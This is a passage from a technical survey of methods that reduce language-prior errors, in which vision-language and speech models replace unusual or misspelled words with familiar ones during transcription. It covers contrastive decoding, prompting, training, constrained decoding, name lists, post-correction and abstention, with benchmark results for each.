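The multiplier w starts at 0 and grows with every token, because Favero and colleagues found that the image has less influence as a caption gets longer. In terms of λ, the weight of the prior starts at 1 and decays exponentially. At an illustrative decay rate of 1% per token, it would be about 0.6 after 50 tokens, 0.37 after 100 and below 0.01 after 500. This may suit a caption, but a page of text can run to several hundred tokens, and by the end the system would have almost no prior left to help it read a smudged word.

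M3ID skips the correction when the model assigns a high probability to the next token. This avoids penalizing obvious words, such as "butter" after "peanut". But it has the same weakness as VCD's cut-off, since a model that assigns a very high probability to "problem" will write it whatever the page shows. With LLaVA 13B, an older VLM, M3ID reduced hallucinated objects in captions by 25%.

Similar methods exist for translation and audio. *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding* (2023) presents a method that favors translations that are probable given the real source sentence but improbable given a random one. A translation detached from the source should be about equally probable with either, so the method penalizes it. A single overridden word is harder to correct this way. When a translator renders the stretched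 word "niceeee" as the plain German "nett", both "nett" and a stretched German equivalent are much more probable with the real source than with a random one, so the method hardly separates them.

*How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) compares several methods for models that answer questions about sound, including one that adds noise to the recording. Another method, audio-aware decoding, removes the recording, as *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) explains. This is similar to how Meng and colleagues zeroed out the sound.

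### The same methods on Greek and Arabic pages

Results on describing photographs are a poor guide to transcription, but Karamolegkou and colleagues also tried VCD and M3ID on their scans of Greek and Arabic books. The table shows the change in median character error rate in percentage points, where a negative number is an improvement.

| Method | Greek, Qwen3-VL-2B | Greek, Qwen3-VL-8B | Arabic, Qwen3-VL-2B | Arabic, Qwen3-VL-8B |
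|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3ID | −1.1 | −1.7 | +7.8 | +2.9 |
| VCD | +0.3 | +0.1 | −3.0 | −0.5 |

M3ID helped both models in Greek and harmed both in Arabic, while VCD helped in Arabic and made no significant difference in Greek. Karamolegkou and colleagues scored whole pages in Greek and single lines in Arabic, so only the directions of the effects can be compared between the languages. They also didn't adjust the significance tests for the number of comparisons, but the reversal appears in both models.

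Nobody has explained this result. Text length seems to predict the opposite, because M3ID's correction starts at zero and should affect a short Arabic line less than a long Greek page. Image gain doesn't explain it either. The two models' correct tokens had a higher median gain than their wrong words in Arabic and a lower one in Greek, so a method that rewards image gain might be expected to help in Arabic and do harm in Greek. VCD comes closer to that pattern, while M3ID does the reverse. But the medians compare tokens in different places on the page, and a decoder has to choose between candidates for the same place.

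A lower error rate on ordinary print doesn't show that a model has stopped overriding odd words. A perturbation test with and without each method would be more informative. In the meantime, contrastive decoding is worth testing on a sample of an archive before it is used on the rest, because success in one script evidently doesn't carry over to another.

### Adjusting the network as it reads

Other methods intervene earlier, before the model has computed its final logits. Shu and colleagues, who edited the "MOTEL" sign to read "MMOTEL", found that the layers of a VLM differ in how strongly they favor the wrong, more plausible answer. Layers that paid more attention to the text in the image tended to favor it less. Their method uses this in three steps:

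1. Find the parts of the image that probably contain text, from the model's own attention.
2. Pick the layer that attends most to those parts.
3. Mix that layer's internal state into the last layer's, with a weight of 10%.

On TextHalu-Bench, the benchmark from Shu and colleagues, this method raised the F1 score of Qwen2.5-VL from 48.3 to 53.8 and that of Mini-Monkey, a smaller model, from 46.5 to 50.6. LLaVA-NeXT gained only 0.6 points, which they attribute to its weak reading ability. This is plausible, because a layer can't supply letters that the model never recognized. The scores don't show how much of the gain comes from fewer overridden words.

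The amount of mixing matters a great deal. When Shu and colleagues replaced the last layer's state completely, the model performed poorly on every benchmark. When they replaced it only at the positions of the text, the model hallucinated less but became noticeably worse at reading ordinary signs. Mixing states inside the network therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing λ.

PAR, the method that Yao and colleagues developed along with the GlitchText test, targets passages a model knows by heart. It has two parts, and neither needs any training:

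- Positional perturbation disturbs the model's record of word order. Many language models represent a token's position by rotating parts of its internal numbers through an angle that depends on the position. PAR adds structured noise to those angles. Reciting a passage depends on knowing exactly what came before, so this presumably makes the memorized continuation harder to follow.
- Foveal attention recycling looks for steps where the language prior is overconfident. It then moves some of the model's attention back to the important regions of the image. (The fovea is the part of the eye that sees fine detail.)

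Yao and colleagues report that PAR reduces the character error rate by 12%, with the clearest benefit on long texts, and that the models keep their performance on standard benchmarks. Unlike M3ID, which leaves confident predictions alone, PAR treats too much confidence from the prior as a warning sign. That seems better suited to overriding, where the model often assigns high confidence to the wrong word. PAR could misfire on a familiar passage printed without errors, where high confidence is justified, though the benchmark results suggest that this does little damage.

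### Asking the model not to correct

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to correct the text. Lee and colleagues repeated part of the FaithC4 test with a longer prompt, which warned that the document might contain typos, scrambled words or random characters and added "do not correct or fix any words". Across two models and three kinds of alteration, the longer prompt reduced the error that alterations add to a page by between 30% and 48%. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the added error on scrambled pages fell from 2.04 to 1.07 points.

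Those figures make the prompt look slightly better than it is, because they subtract the error rate on clean pages, which the prompt also raised. Adding the clean rate back gives the total word error rate.

| Page | Qwen3-VL-4B, usual prompt | Qwen3-VL-4B, no-correction prompt | Qwen3.5-4B, usual prompt | Qwen3.5-4B, no-correction prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.29% | 0.66% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
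| Scrambled words | 2.33% | 1.73% | 1.73% | 1.38% |
| Lookalike letters | 2.34% | 1.99% | 1.88% | 1.44% |
| Random letters | 1.98% | 1.79% | 0.99% | 0.84% |

The total fell by 10% to 26%. If every wrong word does equal harm, the prompt reduces Qwen3-VL-4B's errors only in a collection where more than about 38% of the pages have this many scrambled words. For Qwen3.5-4B, the threshold is about 20%. Few real collections have that many such pages. But wrong words don't all do equal harm, and an archivist may accept a few more visible misreadings in exchange for fewer silent corrections. The archivist would most want to know how many words the models restored with the new prompt, but Lee and colleagues don't report this.

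The prompt probably changes the prior more than it reduces its weight. A reader who expects typos finds "prbolem" less surprising. On a clean page that expectation is wrong, which may be why the models made more mistakes there. Prompts full of hesitations work on Whisper in a similar way. Prompts don't always work, as the transcripts of the Uruguayan files showed.

Lee and colleagues also turned on the models' thinking mode along with the new prompt, and the added error hardly changed. This is almost no evidence about the effect of reasoning, because Qwen3-VL-4B wrote no reasoning and Qwen3.5-4B produced only empty reasoning blocks. Oddly, Qwen3-VL-4B's clean error rate fell back to 0.29% in this run. Since the whole side effect disappeared without any visible reasoning, it may depend on small details of the prompt setup.

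Shu and colleagues raised Mini-Monkey's score by a similarly small 0.3 points by asking it to look at the text regions before answering. Reasoning gives a model more chances to notice an odd spelling, but also more chances to reject that reading, as the SceneFaith results suggest.

### Training a model to copy

Training can change how a model handles unusual text. The most striking result is from Wang and colleagues, where a small Qwen model preserved few altered words before further training and nearly all of them afterward. None of the prompt or decoding methods above produced nearly as large an improvement, though none was evaluated on the same test.

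Favero and colleagues show how a model can learn from its own outputs, without human labels. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other:

1. Have the model describe an image with M3ID switched on. This is the preferred output.
2. Have it continue the same prompt without seeing the image. This is the rejected output.
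3. Train the model on many such pairs.

Combined with M3ID, this training reduced LLaVA 13B's hallucinated objects by 28%, compared with 25% for M3ID alone. The small difference is not surprising, since the model learned from examples generated with M3ID.

Pairs for transcription could be much more precise. If a program plants the misspelling "prbolem" on a page, the faithful answer is "prbolem" and the tempting wrong one is "problem", so it can produce any number of exact pairs. The choice of examples still matters. Shu and colleagues retrained Mini-Monkey with misleading questions and answers, and its score on TextHalu-Bench rose by only one point.

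Other researchers give some parts of the text more weight in training. *HisDoc-OCR*, a system for historical Chinese documents, does this for the first occurrence of each character. A model can often predict later occurrences from the text it has already transcribed, but it has to read the first one from the page. *HisDoc-OCR* also writes the page's layout into the transcript and trains the model to focus its attention.

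In speech, rare words are often hard to recognize because several spellings fit nearly the same sound. *PAC* (2025) argues that ordinary training doesn't explicitly teach a recognizer to tell such words apart, and that a bias toward familiar words then makes it miss the rare ones. Its method therefore trains the recognizer on pronunciations as well as spellings. This improves the evidence without changing the weight of the prior, so it avoids the trade-off of lowering λ.

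Training for faithful copying could bring that trade-off back. A model trained on thousands of pages with planted errors may come to expect errors, and might read a smudged "problem" as "prbolem". To rule this out, a test would need to include clearly printed misspellings and smudged but correctly spelled words on the same pages, and score them separately. A model that has learned to detect how clear the print is should do well on both, which no single value of λ can achieve.

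## Constraining and checking the output

Contrastive decoding and training change how probable each token is. Constrained decoding removes some tokens altogether. At each step, a program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1 again:

**new p(token) = p(token) / total probability of all permitted tokens**

In the smudged letter, the system had written "Thoms" and gave "o" a probability of about 77% and "e" about 23%. Suppose the archive has a complete register of its correspondents, which lists a Thomsen but no Thomson. The program can then rule out "o", which raises "e" to 100%. This works because the register contains accurate information about the letter. A general dictionary of surnames might list only Thomson, which would rule out "e" and make the system write "Thomson" even from a perfectly sharp scan. A dictionary of English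 words would rule out "prbolem", so the system would correct a misspelling that a faithful transcript has to keep.

Rescaling also hides the conflict between the model's predictions and the constraint. If the permitted tokens had a combined probability of only 1%, one of them can still have a probability of 100% after rescaling. A program can preserve evidence of the conflict by recording the combined probability before rescaling.

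Format rules are safer than restricting the output to a list of known values, but they resolve fewer ambiguities. If product codes contain only capitals and digits, a format rule can stop a system from writing a lowercase "l" for a "1", but it can't tell a 3 from an 8. Restricting the output to codes in a catalogue would often resolve that ambiguity too. But if a page shows a code that the catalogue lacks, the system would have to write a wrong code that matches a real product, and looking it up later wouldn't reveal the error. Similarly, a rule that dates must exist would prevent the system from writing "31 June" even when the page shows it.

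### Masks for one script

VLMs sometimes put Latin letters into Arabic lines, so Karamolegkou and colleagues tested a mask on their Greek and Arabic scans. It blocked every token containing characters from outside the target script, apart from spaces and some punctuation. It also blocked digits, to stop the models from copying page numbers and falling into loops. The table shows the change in median character error rate, in percentage points.

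| Model | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +74.7 | +0.1 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | +64.5 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +62.1 | +0.1 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | +57.5 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | +12.0 | +79.2 |

The mask made the Greek output of four models almost useless but hardly affected the same models in Arabic. The size of the remaining vocabulary may explain part of this. Qwen3-VL-2B kept 4,197 tokens in Arabic but only 769 in Greek, and olmOCR-2 and LightOnOCR kept nearly the same numbers. DeepSeek-OCR doesn't fit this explanation. It kept 3,426 tokens in Arabic, about the same share of its vocabulary as the other models, yet it was the only one whose Arabic output collapsed. In Greek it kept 862, slightly more than the others, and was the least affected. The mask therefore needs to be tested on each model, because the number of permitted tokens doesn't reliably predict its effect.

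Even where the mask did no harm, it could prevent few errors. Latin letters accounted for almost none of the errors on the Arabic scans. A script mask also permits every ordinary word in the script, so it can't stop a model from replacing a rare Greek word with a common one.

### Constraining the output to a source text

When the source is already digital text, it can supply the constraint. The simplest version permits only tokens that continue some passage of the source. This prevents invented words, but it doesn't determine which passage to copy or where to stop. It also fails if the answer needs anything that isn't in the source, such as the formatting around a contract clause.

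CopyGen, the method that Zhang and colleagues tested on contracts, papers, code and random keys, is more flexible. It leaves the language model unchanged and adds a few small trained components, which work in three stages:

1. **Detect copying.** CopyGen finds the longest stretch at the end of the output that also appears word for word in the source. If the stretch is long enough, a small classifier decides whether to start copying.
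2. **Propose a span.** Another component predicts how many tokens to copy, and CopyGen takes that many from the matching place in the source.
3. **Verify it.** The language model processes the proposed tokens, and CopyGen computes a margin for each one. It accepts tokens up to the first one that fails and discards the rest.

**margin = logit of the source token − logit of its best rival + learned correction**

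A token passes if its margin is above zero. The correction is small, but it can reverse a close decision, such as the one in which a model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv". At the end of a passage, the correction can act in the opposite direction and stop the model from copying too much.

The table shows the share of exact copies, averaged over three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the results for the simple mask that permits only continuations of the source.

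| Task | No constraint | CopyGen | Relative gain from CopyGen | Simple source mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7% | 23.6% | 72% | 0% |
| Papers | 62.3% | 86.4% | 39% | 62.5% |
| Code | 76.9% | 82.7% | 8% | 89.4% |
| Random keys | 54.5% | 88.4% | 62% | 54.5% |
| Average | 51.9% | 70.3% | 36% | 51.6% |

Contracts had the largest relative gain, but more than three quarters of the answers were still wrong. On code, the simple mask beat CopyGen.

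The learned correction produced nearly all of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, the three models averaged 51.8%, the same as with no constraint. This is expected, because without the correction CopyGen accepts a source token only if the model already rates it most likely. CopyGen therefore improves accuracy by giving the source more weight where the model is uncertain. The correction has a maximum size, so it could still fail when the model assigns a much higher probability to a different token.

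This method can't be applied directly to a scan or a recording. To compute the margin, CopyGen needs the next token in the source, and neither a scan nor a recording contains tokens. Another recognizer's transcript could serve as the source, but CopyGen would then copy that recognizer's mistakes.

### Lists of expected names

In speech recognition, users often know some of the names in advance, from a meeting invitation or a customer database. Contextual biasing raises the probability of these names without ruling out other words. Suppose a recording fits Thomsen and Thomson equally well and the prior favors Thomson by 40 to 1. If Thomsen is on the list, multiplying its odds by 100 puts it ahead by 2.5 to 1. But the recognizer will then also write Thomsen when the speaker means a Mr Thomson who is not on the list.

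*No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (Cochran, Dodson and Nore, 2026) traces the technique to a production recognizer in 2015. It notes that researchers have always known about the opposite failure, over-biasing, in which the recognizer writes a listed name that nobody said. Some systems build the list into the decoder. Newer ones, based on large language models, can receive it in the prompt.

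In *How to Recognize New Words*, Huber and Waibel (2026) compared the two approaches. They added two list mechanisms to Whisper. One adds each listed item to the vocabulary as a single new token. The other looks up the most relevant item, if any, at each step. They also put the lists in the prompts of three speech models. The table shows error rates on rare words in YouTube recordings. The first list contains only rare words from the utterance itself, and the longer lists add words that don't occur in it.

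| System | No list | Spoken words only | With 100 others | With 250 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, list as new tokens | 48.1% | 5.7% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| Whisper, list lookup | 48.1% | 16.9% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni, prompt | 51.6% | 5.1% | 20.9% | 27.0% |
| VibeVoice-ASR, prompt | 60.2% | 4.2% | 21.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-ASR, prompt | 56.8% | 24.5% | 41.3% | 48.3% |

The fall from 48.1% to 5.7% is an 88% reduction, but that list contains about one word per utterance, so the models are nearly given the answer. In the columns with unspoken words, which are closer to real use, the mechanisms built into Whisper lose little of their gain, while the prompted models lose much of theirs. The prompted models also do better with words near the start of the list, although list position has nothing to do with the audio.

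Over-biasing is still a risk when the list is built into the decoder. Most of the extra errors from the new-token method were insertions of listed words. On recordings of company earnings calls, a list of 250 wrong words raised the method's overall word error rate from 13.5% to 16.0%.

Filtering the list first helps the prompted models. Huber and Waibel used Qwen3-Omni to check whether each listed word occurred in the recording. With 250 unspoken words on the original list, filtering lowered VibeVoice-ASR's error rate on rare words in the earnings calls from 16.4% to 12.1%. Filtering requires one extra query per listed word.

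Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Transcribe*, measured how much a good list of names helps and a bad one harms by giving models the same recordings with different lists. Their benchmark, RACE-Bench, has 9,136 English and Chinese utterances. Qwen3-Omni missed 10.3% of the names with a list of the correct names, 17.2% with lists that a search program had retrieved, and 44.2% with no list. These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary speech, because another recognizer had already missed a name in each of the benchmark's real recordings. A list of wrong names that sounded plausible left Qwen3-Omni's word error rate at 6.5%, but nearly doubled Kimi-Audio's, from 7.2% to 13.7%.

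Wang and colleagues then trained a version of Qwen3-Omni to write a short description of the recording before the transcript, mentioning only the listed names that the audio supports. It missed 3.4% of names with the correct list and 12.9% with retrieved lists, and a wrong list raised its word error rate by only 0.1 points. A language model had proposed corrections to the reference transcripts, and an audit found about 90% of them accurate. The main mistake in the rest was replacing what the speaker actually pronounced with the standard spelling.

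*Contextual Earnings-22* (Durmus, Cen and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on 15-second clips from earnings calls. Lists improved the recognition of names in all six, but some individual transcripts show over-biasing. In one clip, a speaker says "Good morning Johan". Without a list, a system from Argmax, the company where the researchers work, wrote "Yoran". With a list that included both Johan and Julien, it wrote "Julien". A reader might query "Yoran", which is wrong but close to the sound, whereas "Julien" is the name of another person on the same call. In other clips, a list led Whisper to repeat the company name "Sify" more than a dozen times and OpenAI's transcription service to respond in Swedish.

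Supplying context can also bring little overall benefit. Cochran and colleagues reprocessed 19 cassette sides of interviews from Skagway, Alaska, with and without the names, biographies and local vocabulary that a volunteer had entered. For OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe, the median change in word error rate was an increase of 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The error rate on listed words fell from 23.7% to 22.0%, but those words made up only 4.6% of the text. The model wrote 75 more of the listed terms that were in the reference, but the number of extra listed terms, beyond those in the reference, rose from 18 to 48. The count of extra terms comes from a later analysis, and the researchers' preplanned test detected no over-biasing.

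Listing names can also cause errors in the words around them. In *CLAR* (2026), a study of name lists in Mandarin speech recognition, a list retrieved from 400 candidates cut the error rate on listed words from about 13% to 2.8%. With a pool of the 226 names that the recognizer usually missed, the error rate on all other characters rose from 0.76% to 1.03%.

### Correcting a transcript without the input

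A language model can also revise a finished transcript. This is cheap, because it needs only the text, but the text doesn't show whether an odd spelling came from the writer or from the recognizer. Suppose a writer misspelled 10 words on a page and the recognizer copied all 10 faithfully. A corrector repairs 60% of the recognizer's own errors and also "repairs" 8 of the writer's misspellings. (The numbers are invented.)

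| | Noisy transcript | Accurate transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition errors before correction | 100 | 5 |
| Recognition errors repaired | 60 | 3 |
| Writer's misspellings changed | 8 | 8 |
| Errors after correction | 48 | 10 |

Correction halves the errors in the first transcript and doubles them in the second. Only 2 of the writer's 10 misspellings remain in each, so the loss of faithfulness is the same. The corrector also cannot undo an earlier override, because the override leaves no trace in the transcript.

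Results on historical documents mostly follow this pattern. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) reports large gains on noisy text and a risk of over-correction on already accurate text. The competition's scoring ignores spelling differences, so it can't penalize a corrector for modernizing the spelling. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), every system became less accurate after a language model revised its output. One revision changed the correct Latin word "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores".

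Factors other than noise also matter. Karamolegkou and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B revise transcripts without the images, which significantly improved the output of four of seven systems in Greek but worsened that of six of seven in Arabic. The six included Tesseract, even though it was the least accurate system on the Arabic scans and left plenty of errors to fix. Perhaps the corrector has learned less about the Arabic of these books. The output of Kraken, the most accurate system in Arabic, worsened most. Its median error rate rose by 4.5 points, more than doubling.

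*Rewrite, Then Veto* (2026) proposes limiting the damage from a language model's edits by accepting or rejecting them one at a time. This check would be most useful if it compared each edit with the image, because the model made its edits without access to it.

### Comparing two readings

Another check is to run two different kinds of system on the same page and inspect the words on which they disagree. A traditional recognizer pairs well with a VLM because its prior is so weak. In examples from *PP-OCRv6* (2026), a traditional recognizer with at most 34.5 million parameters keeps deliberate misspellings and repeated characters that GPT-5.5 and other large VLMs change. Its developers chose these examples, but the results are consistent with those from FaithC4, in which Tesseract restored none of the scrambled words.

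Comparing the output of two VLMs is a weaker check. Gardella and colleagues found that VLMs often invent different words for an unreadable passage, so a comparison could expose the invented text. But "prbolem" has one obvious correction, so two models with similar priors may well both write "problem", and the comparison would miss the change.

Gardella and colleagues suggest combining traditional systems with VLMs, though they haven't tested it. On their Uruguayan scans, the median word error rate was 25.2% for docTR, a traditional system, and 5.0% for the best VLM. At those rates, docTR would get about 100 words wrong on a 400-word page and the VLM about 20, so anyone checking where the two disagree would mostly be reviewing docTR's mistakes. Reviewing only the disagreements over names, dates and numbers would make the work manageable. Traditional systems make far fewer errors on clean modern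 print, so checking every disagreement is realistic there.

Someone also has to settle each disagreement by looking at the image. A language model that sees only the two spellings would tend to choose the more common name.

### Flagging doubtful words and abstaining

A system could also flag low-confidence words or leave them untranscribed. The obvious measure of confidence is each token's probability, but this combines the evidence with the prior. The system would flag the smudged surname, because the probability of "Thomson" is only 77%, but it might not flag a clearly printed "prbolem", because a strong prior can push the probability of "problem" close to 100%. Gardella and colleagues leave open whether uncertainty is higher for invented or substituted text.

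Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, test whether a reading is stable:

1. Make four copies of a cropped word image, each slightly shifted, trimmed or rescaled.
2. Have the same model read the original and the copies.
3. Discard readings that are too long for the space the text occupies.
4. Accept the most common reading if at least three readings remain, at least half of them agree exactly, and the others don't differ too much. Otherwise, abstain.

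Across three models and two sets of word images, the method accepted between 89.0% and 96.2% of the images. For LLaVA-Phi3 on one set of 3,000 images, 76.7% of the accepted readings were exactly right, compared with 13.2% of the rejected ones. By these figures, the method rejected about 270 wrong readings but still accepted about 630.

It was much better at stopping runaway output. It cut readings with a character error rate of at least 200% from 33.7 per thousand to 0.3, while a token-probability threshold that accepted about as many images cut them only to 19.6. Five readings cost about 4.5 times as much as one.

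Stability is a weak test for overriding, though. A model that reads "MMOTEL" as "MOTEL" because it expects that word will probably do so in all five versions. Gong and colleagues did not test misspelled words. Output length is even less informative, since "problem" has as many letters as "prbolem". When Karamolegkou and colleagues rejected outputs that were much longer than the reference, no system's median error rate improved in either language. (An archive couldn't apply that rule anyway, because it has no reference to compare with.)

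*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) instead uses probes on a VLM's internal representations to decide when to abstain. This could in principle catch a stable error if the letters can still be decoded from those representations, as the "um"s missing from Qwen3-ASR's transcripts could be. The probe would need training on examples of the model overriding its input, which could be produced by planting misspellings.

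### Keeping the original within reach

For all of these checks, someone eventually has to go back to the page or the recording. An archive can make this quick by storing the position of each word, so that clicking on a doubtful name brings up that part of the image. Timestamps serve the same purpose for speech. Traditional pipelines usually locate the text before they read it, so each word comes with its position. A VLM that returns plain text gives no positions, so a separate program has to align its transcript with the page.

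A fluent transcript can also bias human reviewers. Someone who has just read "Mr Thomson" may see an "o" in the image even if the page has a different letter. It would be safer to show the image first, have the reviewer type the name, and only then compare it with the transcript.
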